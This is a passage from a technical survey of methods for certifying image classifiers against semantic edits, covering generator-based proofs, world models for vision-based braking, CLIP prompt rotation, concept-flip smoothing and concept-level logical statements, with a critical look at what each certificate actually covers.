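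The certificates don't cover pixel noise either. Bharadhwaj and colleagues changed the brightness of real pictures directly and checked 1,000 that AuditAI had certified. They counted 96 as vulnerable to a pixel attack for a model trained at 25% of the reference size and 85 for one trained at 75%. Their verifier was incomplete, so the true numbers may be lower.

### Generated pictures and real edits

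The main objection to all these proofs is the coverage error, which arises because they concern pictures from a generator, while an attacker or a camera supplies real ones. If the generator never draws thick red frames, a proof that a face matcher is stable under "glasses" does not cover them. The opposite error is also possible, since a generator that draws impossible faces can make a proof fail because of pictures that nobody will ever submit.

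Yuan and colleagues accept that GCert can't certify edits missing from its generator's training data. They reply that no verifier gives guarantees about properties it hasn't checked, and that users can add the missing pictures, often only a few dozen, to the training data. That works for gaps that somebody has noticed, but an attacker will look for the others. A buyer told that a system is "certified against glasses" also probably won't realise that the certificate covers only the glasses that one generator can produce.

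Wong and Kolter measured how closely a generative model can reproduce real edits by searching for the latent code whose output best matches each altered image. If 300 randomly chosen real edits all have a close match, one can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such edits lack one. That may be enough for natural changes such as fog, but not for an attacker, who can deliberately choose edits without a match.

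Another answer is to add a pixel margin, which means proving that the prediction holds for every picture within a distance ε of every generated one:

$$m\big(\mathrm{Gen}(z+t\,n) + \delta\big) > 0 \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le T \text{ and } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

If each real edit lies within ε of some generated picture, the proof covers the real edits too. In the one-pixel example, a margin of ε = 0.1 lets the pixel be up to 0.1 brighter than in the generated picture, so the proof holds up to t = 0.7 instead of 0.75.

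A large enough margin would close the gap completely, but generators make large errors. Even Wong and Kolter's best matches for corrupted pictures were probably off by more than the common pixel budget. The margin also has to cover the error at the worst pixel rather than the typical one. If the generator draws a dark frame one pixel too far to the left, the error at its edge might be 0.5, and a margin that wide includes a plain grey rectangle.

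A verifier could easily remove some of the error by doing what Khine and colleagues' latent-chord attack does, which is to add the difference between two generated pictures to the real photograph. This is the same as adding the difference between the photograph and its unedited reconstruction to every generated picture. That difference is fixed, so adding it makes the proof hardly any harder. The proof would then start from the real photograph, although the generator would still produce the glasses.

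When a verifier finds a counterexample, a code that changes the prediction, people can also generate its image and check whether it shows a believable face that should keep its label. If it does, the classifier has a real weakness, even if the generator is poor elsewhere. A successful proof can't be checked this way, because the images that might refute it are the ones the generator can't produce.

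### Generators that replace a camera

Recent work on cars and aircraft shows how much the choice of generator affects what a verifier can prove. In these systems, a network uses camera images to control braking or steering, which changes the next image. Proving that a car will stop in time requires a model of the camera image at every position, so researchers replace the camera with a generator that produces an image from the car's distance and speed. Any looseness in the bounds on one image carries over to the next position and builds up over many steps.

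Earlier generators for this purpose were generative adversarial networks that also took a few random numbers as input, to make their images more varied. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that these numbers do harm because they have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values are realistic and the verifier has to cover a wide range of them. They replace the earlier generators with a world model, a network that learns what an environment looks like, and theirs produces exactly one image for each state.

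On a braking task and three standard control problems, the new generator's images were closer to the real camera's, with a mean squared error 3.2 to 16.6 times lower. The proofs were also tighter, since the gap between the lowest and highest possible safety margins the verifier computes for each set of starting states was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an adversarial network. For balancing a pole on a cart, the gap shrank from 0.963 to 0.014.

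Part of this gain arises because the proof covers less. It considers only one picture per state, which leaves out fog, evening light and everything else that can vary while the car is in the same place. Training also rewards the generator for pictures that make the controller act as it would on real ones. This helped in the tests, but Geng and colleagues found that giving this reward too much weight fits the generator to the controller instead of the camera.

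In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) restore the variation in a more useful form. Their generator takes the car's state and a few numbers that represent physical conditions such as lighting. A range of these numbers then corresponds to a range of conditions that people can understand, much like an attribute range, and the proof covers the whole range at every step.

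The test case was emergency braking in a driving simulator, with the possible starting distances and speeds divided into 10,000 cells. Similarity in the table is a standard score of how well the generator reproduces the structure of unseen camera pictures, where 1 means identical.

| Generator | Parameters | Similarity | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
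| Adversarial network, greyscale | 430,000 | 0.449 | Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Adversarial network, greyscale | 430,000 | 0.449 | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | 29,000 | 0.823 | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The first two rows use the same generator, so the improvement between them comes entirely from a better verifier. It took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. About 58% of the proofs needed backward analysis, which starts from the collisions and works out which earlier states could lead to them.

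Whether colour pictures could be verified depended on the generator. The earlier colour generator, an adversarial network with 3.86 million parameters, produced a verification problem too large for the processor's memory, and its similarity score was only 0.489. A world model less than a hundredth of that size was both more faithful and easier to verify. With it, the verifier settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and nearly all the others had yet to be analysed.

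Most of the failures have little to do with vision. At full braking, the simulated car decelerates at 7.93 metres per second squared, so from nearly a third of the starting states no controller could stop it in time. That probably explains why such different generators gave almost the same number of failures.

The coverage error remains. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their world models on simulated pictures, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the generator's output to real camera images. The colour model's typical error is 0.118 per pixel value. Even if that is measured on a scale from −1 to 1, it equals 0.059 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the common pixel budget.

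The colour result also depended on replacing the part of the controller that estimates distance. The original benchmark uses an attention network for this, and attention is hard to bound. In about ten hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. However, the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

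## Certifying over concepts and text prompts

A proof through a generative model needs a generator that can produce the attribute, and it covers only the images the generator can produce. Other methods describe the change by name, such as "triangular" or "has wheels", and work with the numbers a network uses to represent such features. Some of these proofs take almost no computation, but it is harder to say which photographs they cover.

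### Rotating an image towards a prompt

CLIP, the pair of networks that SemDiff used to learn attributes from words, can also classify images. It turns each class name into a prompt, such as "a photo of a gyoza", and computes an embedding of length 1 for each prompt. It also computes an embedding z of length 1 for the image, then chooses the class whose prompt embedding has the largest inner product with z.

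Yang and colleagues certify this classifier without producing any edited pictures. To vary the shape of a gyoza, they take the embeddings of two prompts, "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". These two vectors span a plane. The photograph's embedding splits into a part inside the plane, of length r, and a perpendicular part $z_\perp$. The edit rotates the first part and leaves the second alone:

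$$z(\varphi) = r\,(\cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2) + z_\perp.$$

Here $e_1$ is the embedding of the source prompt, and $e_2$ is the direction in the plane perpendicular to $e_1$, on the same side as the target prompt. The photograph starts at the angle its own embedding has in the plane, and rotating it towards the target is supposed to make the gyoza more triangular.

The margin between the correct class y and a rival c is the inner product of $z(\varphi)$ with $u_y - u_c$, the difference between their prompt embeddings. It therefore has the form

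$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

where A, B and C are the inner products of $r e_1$, $r e_2$ and $z_\perp$ with that difference. Suppose A = 0.10, B = −0.10 and C = 0.02, and the photograph starts at 0°. The margin starts at 0.12. The first two terms combine into 0.141 cos(φ + 45°), so the margin reaches zero when cos(φ + 45°) = −0.141, at φ = 53°. The classifier keeps its answer up to that angle and prefers the rival just beyond it.

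Yang and colleagues solve this equation for every pair of classes and sort the solutions, which divides the range into intervals with one answer each. The result is deterministic and exact. It needs no sampling and no bounds on CLIP's layers, because the proof starts from the image encoder's output. For one photograph of a gyoza, the answer first changed 77% of the way to "triangular", when it became "samosa". On the way to "soft", it changed to "dumplings" at 63%, and on the way to "on a plate", it never changed.

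These percentages depend on where the range ends. Yang and colleagues end it at the angle of either the target prompt or a reference photograph that shows the target attribute. Two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are only 26° apart, so in the worked example the label would stay the same over the whole range. With a reference photograph at 60°, it would stay the same over 89% of the range.

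The classifier may have been right to change its answer to "samosa". When Yang and colleagues searched the dataset for photographs close to the fully rotated embedding, they found samosas, so the embedding may represent a samosa rather than a triangular gyoza.

### Where a real edited photograph would land

The proof covers an edited photograph only if its CLIP embedding lies on the rotated path, which the mathematics does not imply. Yang and colleagues assume that inner products with a prompt measure how strongly an attribute is present, and that editing one attribute leaves $z_\perp$ unchanged. But a real triangular gyoza also has different folds, shadows and edges, and these differences may change $z_\perp$.

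They allow for error by letting the true embedding lie within a distance δ of the rotated one. This can change the margin by at most $\delta\,\|u_y-u_c\|$, so the answer is guaranteed wherever the margin is larger than that. If δ is 0.04 and the two class embeddings are 0.5 apart, the margin can change by at most 0.02. In the worked example, the margin falls to 0.02 at 45°, so the guarantee ends there instead of at 53°.

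Choosing δ is difficult. Yang and colleagues define it as a limit on the distance between the embeddings of a picture and a matching text. In CLIP, a photograph and a suitable caption typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, which puts their embeddings about 1.18 apart. Because the embedding has length 1, the margin can never exceed $\|u_y-u_c\|$, so no certificate is possible once δ reaches 1. Matching pairs are typically farther apart than that, so the assumption, taken literally, would rule out every certificate.

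The proof needs a limit on the distance between the edited photograph's embedding and the rotated one, which could be much smaller. Yang and colleagues did not estimate the real misalignment, which they say would need extra annotation and calibration. Instead, they chose values of δ, sampled embeddings within that distance of the path, and found that the answer almost always stayed the same where they had certified it. The theorem already guarantees this, so the test checks the calculation but doesn't show whether the embeddings of edited photographs lie within δ of the rotated ones.

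The gap could be large. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to each of two prompts 26° apart, r is about 0.31, and rotating by the full 26° moves the embedding by only 0.14. Two photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have embeddings 0.45 apart, so an edit that changes the picture that much would have to move the embedding mostly in other directions, which the proof holds fixed.

The wording of the prompts also matters, because the rotation depends on the small difference between two prompts that are already similar. Yang and colleagues found that synonyms and small template changes give similar embeddings, and concluded that the method isn't overly sensitive to wording. However, if the source and target prompts have a similarity of 0.95, and a synonym for the target has a similarity of 0.98 to the original wording, the synonym can still turn $e_2$ by up to 40°, which may move the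 point where the label changes.

### Comparison with sequences of pictures

For a more direct test, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of pictures in which an attribute changes gradually, some generated with multimodal language models and others assembled from real photographs. They fitted a circular arc to the CLIP embeddings of each sequence and measured the share of the arc on which the answer stayed the same. The discrepancy score is the average difference between this share and the share a method predicts. For comparison, they applied ExactLine, described earlier, to the straight line between the first and last pictures.

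The table gives a selection of the results, in percentage points, where lower is better.

| Pictures | Subject and attribute | ExactLine | Rotation to a prompt | Rotation to a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Pets, texture | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Generated | Flowers, shape | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Generated | Food, colour | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Real | Cars, colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
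| Real | Human actions, viewpoint | 30.1 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| Real | Aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Real | Aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Real | Everyday objects, style | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| Real | Food, shape | 14.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rotation usually does better than ExactLine, often by a wide margin. The version that uses only prompts does worse for the colour of food, the background of aircraft and the style of everyday objects, although Yang and colleagues describe their method as consistently better. The version that ends at a photograph never does worse, but it needs an example of the target attribute. For the viewpoint of aircraft, both versions are off by more than a quarter of the range on average.

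ExactLine is also a weak baseline here because it considers the straight line between two photographs, where every intermediate image overlays both photographs. Its guarantee assumes a network of linear layers and ReLUs, but the image encoder in these tests is a vision transformer, so ExactLine's figures here are presumably approximate.

The reference path used for comparison favours rotation because it is an arc fitted in CLIP's embedding space, so it already has nearly the shape that the method assumes. Yang and colleagues ordered the real photographs partly by their CLIP similarity to the prompts, then picked representative ones by hand. A photograph that CLIP scores wrongly could therefore be misplaced or left out.

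The version that ends at a photograph has a discrepancy of exactly zero for eight of the 24 combinations of real photographs and attributes, but these perfect scores also deserve some caution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero can occur when the label never changes along the reference path. Such a case shows that the rotation doesn't introduce a false change of label, but it hardly tests whether the rotation can locate a real one.

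Attributes that can be changed by a formula, such as hue, would allow a better test. One could shift a photograph's hue in small steps, pass each picture through CLIP, and measure how far each embedding lies from the rotated path. The largest distance would be a realistic value of δ for those pictures. Without such a measurement, the certificate describes CLIP's embedding space exactly, but its application to photographs is an assumption. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee for arbitrary real changes or for safety-critical use.

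### Smoothing over concept flips

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Interpretable but Fragile?* whether building a classifier around human-named concepts makes it more robust. Such a classifier, called a concept bottleneck model, first predicts concepts such as "red crown" or "long bill" and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Earlier studies disagreed about the effect on robustness. The bottleneck might filter out irrelevant detail, but it might also give an attacker a small number of concepts to target.

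To compare models fairly, Zhang and colleagues put the concepts in the image generator. Partway through the generator, an encoder turns the features into K concepts, each stored as a pair of numbers for "present" and "absent". A decoder turns the concepts back into features, and the rest of the generator produces the image. Swapping the two numbers in a pair flips that concept. An ordinary classifier and a concept bottleneck model then receive the same altered images, so neither has to share the generator's internal concepts.

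The certificate measures robustness by the number of concepts flipped. It uses randomized smoothing, but instead of adding Gaussian noise, it randomly flips each concept with probability ρ before the generator produces each copy of the image.

Suppose ρ is 0.2 and an attacker flips "red crown". The noise alone flips the crown in 20% of the copies, but after the attack 80% of the copies show the flipped crown, so such copies become four times as likely. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of the original copies, then in the worst case all of these errors involve a flipped crown. The error rate then rises to 20%, and the correct answer keeps its majority. An original error rate of 12.5% would rise to 50%, so certifying one flip requires the correct answer on more than 87.5% of the original copies.

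In general, if the attacker flips d concepts and a random copy has m of them flipped, the attack changes that copy's probability by the factor

$$\left(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^{d-2m}.$$

With two flips, copies with both concepts flipped become 16 times as likely, so the required share of correct answers rises to 96.9%. The certificate covers changes to any concepts, up to the certified number, not just changes in one chosen direction.

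### Birds and easy classes

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets. They selected 15 concepts from CUB, which contains 200 bird species. RIVAL-10 has ten easily distinguished classes, such as truck and frog, with 18 concepts. They generated pictures, kept those on which the two classifiers agreed, and used the shared answer as the reference label. They then certified five random sets of 200 pictures, with 1,000 random changes per picture and 95% confidence.

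On the birds, the average certified number of flips was between 0.001 and 0.009 for both models, counting only correctly classified pictures. At most about one picture in a hundred therefore had a certificate against even a single flip. Certificates were this rare because, without smoothing, one random flip changed the ordinary classifier's answer on 42.7% of the pictures and the bottleneck model's on 45.0%.

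Some of those changed predictions may be correct. Bird species differ in features such as crown colour and bill shape, so flipping one of these can turn a picture of one species into a picture of another. Such a concept helps define the label, so it isn't an attribute in the sense used here. Zhang and colleagues did not ask people what the flipped pictures showed, so we can't tell from their results whether a prediction changed because the classifier was fragile or because the picture now showed a different species.

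On RIVAL-10, both models were so stable that the original test barely distinguished them. With ρ = 0.05, the average certificate was exactly 1.000 flips for each. Sampling limited the certificates to one flip, because certifying two at that noise level requires the correct answer on about 99.86% of copies, and even 1,000 unanimous answers establish only about 99.4%. Zhang and colleagues described these results as saturated and added classes to make the task harder.

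The average number of certified flips can also be misleading because it leaves out every picture that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. In a separate test on 400 bird pictures with ten concepts, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with PixPNet, a classifier that matches parts of a picture to learned examples. Raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.30 increased the ordinary network's average certificate from 0.01 to 0.22 flips but reduced its smoothed accuracy from 100% to 12.5%. For both networks, at every noise level, between 1.00% and 1.75% of all pictures had both a correct answer and a certificate against one flip.

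### Attacks on a bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues also attacked both models by following gradients through the classifier and the generator. One attack changed the latent code, and the other changed the numbers that represent the concepts. The table gives the percentage of bird pictures that kept their reference label.

| What the attack changes | Size | Ordinary | Bottleneck | Ordinary, smoothed | Bottleneck, smoothed |
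|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5 | 37.5 | 33.5 | 47.0 |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 33.5 |
| Concept numbers | 0.01 | 72.0 | 60.5 | 80.5 | 71.0 |
| Concept numbers | 0.03 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 55.5 |

The bottleneck model resisted attacks on the latent code better than the ordinary model but resisted attacks on the concepts worse, which fits both sides of the earlier disagreement. Smoothing helped in every row, but smoothing with concept noise lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs from 100% to 88.5% for the ordinary model and 82.5% for the bottleneck model. The concept attack seems to change concept values by small continuous amounts instead of flipping whole concepts, so it doesn't test the flip certificate directly.

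The bottleneck model's advantage under latent attacks doesn't carry over to the latent certificates. With Gaussian noise of 0.10 in the latent code, the average certified radius on birds was 0.103 for the ordinary classifier and 0.092 for the bottleneck model. Under random changes without smoothing, the bottleneck model's answers on birds changed slightly more often than the ordinary classifier's at all nine strengths tested. Only the difference at five flips remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and even that result is less certain than it looks because the five sets of pictures could overlap.

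The bottleneck model seemed to help when Zhang and colleagues added ten classes to RIVAL-10 that were similar to the original ones. Under latent noise of size 0.3, its answer changed on 6.1% of pictures, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50. They suggest that bottlenecks are particularly useful for classes that resemble each other. But when they used another network, DenseNet-161, in the same setting, the bottleneck version changed its answer more often than the ordinary version, on 10.0% of pictures compared with 6.7%.

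Adding concepts didn't consistently help either. With ten flips, the bottleneck model was marginally more stable than the ordinary one with 27 concepts (9.3% of answers changed, against 9.4%) and slightly less stable with 36 (3.1% against 2.7%). Choosing an interpretable model or a longer list of concepts therefore isn't enough alone to ensure robustness.

These certification methods apply to generated images whose concept values are known. For a photograph, an operator would first have to recover the concept values from the image, with the same risk of error as when recovering a latent code.

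### Logical statements about concepts

A certificate can also concern the features behind an answer instead of the answer's stability. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, define a small logical language for such statements. For example, a developer can require that whenever a classifier predicts "truck", the picture contains "wheels" more strongly than "ears":

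$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

The strength of a concept in a picture is the cosine similarity between the picture's CLIP embedding and the average embedding of several captions that mention the concept. Because CLIP already relates words to pictures, nobody has to label pictures with concepts to train a detector.

Mangal and colleagues used ResNet18 as the classifier in their case study. ResNet18 has its own embeddings, so they fitted an affine map, a matrix plus a constant, that translates its embedding w into an approximate CLIP embedding Mw + d. The network's last layer is linear, so every part of the statement becomes a linear inequality in w. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the embedding, but that length appears on both sides of "wheels > ears" and cancels.

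A solver then searches a region for a w that the network classifies as a truck but for which "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". If none exists, the statement holds in that region. Each check took at most a few seconds because the solver handles only the last layer and the map, not the millions of weights that process the pixels.

Choosing the region is the hard part because most possible embeddings correspond to no sensible picture. Mangal and colleagues used a box defined by the range of each of the embedding's 512 numbers over pictures that the network had classified as trucks. Like a box of pixel values, this box also contains combinations that no real picture produces, so a statement can be false somewhere in the box even if it is true of every picture of a truck.

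### Which statements held

Mangal and colleagues derived the statements from RIVAL-10's annotations. They called a concept relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of that class's training pictures, and paired each relevant concept with each irrelevant one. This gave 72 comparisons for trucks and 522 in total. They first checked how often each comparison held on test pictures. For CLIP's embeddings of trucks, the rates were consistently high except in comparisons involving "text", which many trucks carry. The translated ResNet18 embeddings showed a similar pattern.

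For the proofs about ResNet18, Mangal and colleagues kept only comparisons that were true of more than 95% of the training pictures. In the large box for trucks, "rectangular > patterned" had the lowest maximum violation, meaning that it either held most securely or came closest to holding. "Wheels > coloured eyes" had a large violation, but the solver may have found it at a point that no photograph produces, so it doesn't show that the network mistakes eyes for wheels. The researchers attribute many of the violations to such noise in the region.

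Smaller boxes worked better. Restricting them to correctly classified pictures reduced every violation. Splitting the pictures into groups that activate the network in similar ways gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars, and each satisfied a different set of statements. All the statements held in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of these contained a single embedding, so the proof adds nothing to testing that one picture.

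The translation into CLIP's space adds another error. On the test pictures, the affine map explained 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. In one example, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship and CLIP classified it correctly, but the translated embedding was classified as a ship. A result about "wheels" in the translated space may therefore differ from CLIP's result for the photograph itself, which may also differ from a person's judgement.

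Even a statement that holds everywhere wouldn't make the classifier robust to edits. An attacker could repaint a truck until the network classifies it as a frog, and "if truck, then wheels over ears" would remain true because the network no longer predicts "truck". Such statements are better suited to checking predictions while a system is running. If the network predicts "truck" but the ears score exceeds the wheels score, the operator has a reason to look at the picture. Mangal and colleagues suggest this use but did not test it.

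### What counts as one unit of change

The three kinds of proof measure semantic change so differently that their numbers can't be compared.

| Method | Unit of change | What the proof covers | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | An angle of rotation between two prompts | One path of embeddings for each photograph | Exact |
| Zhang and colleagues | One concept flipped in a generator | Every choice of concepts up to a certified number | For a smoothed classifier, with 95% confidence |
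| Mangal and colleagues | None; the order of two concept strengths | A box of embeddings | Exact |

An angle can measure how much an attribute changes, but ten degrees towards "red" may be a much larger or smaller edit than ten degrees towards "triangular". A percentage of the distance to the target prompt has the same problem, so 77% for "triangular" and 63% for "soft" don't mean that the classifier tolerates changes of shape better than changes of softness. The angle also describes only one attribute at a time, or a fixed mixture of several if the target prompt names them together.

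Counting flips makes combinations easy to handle, since a certificate for two flips covers all 105 pairs of the 15 bird concepts. But it gives every flip equal weight, so changing the colour of a bird's eye counts the same as changing the colour of its wings. It also can't represent an attacker who can only make partial changes, such as tinting the wings slightly.

Comparing two concepts only by which is stronger avoids setting a scale, but it ignores how much stronger. The statement "wheels are stronger than ears" holds for both a picture in which wheels are barely stronger and one with no trace of ears.

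Anyone with image software can shift a picture's hue by a third of a turn and see whether the label still fits, but a rotation in CLIP's space doesn't produce a picture to check. Zhang and colleagues' generator produces one for every combination of flips, so viewers could check whether the bird is still the same species after a certified change.
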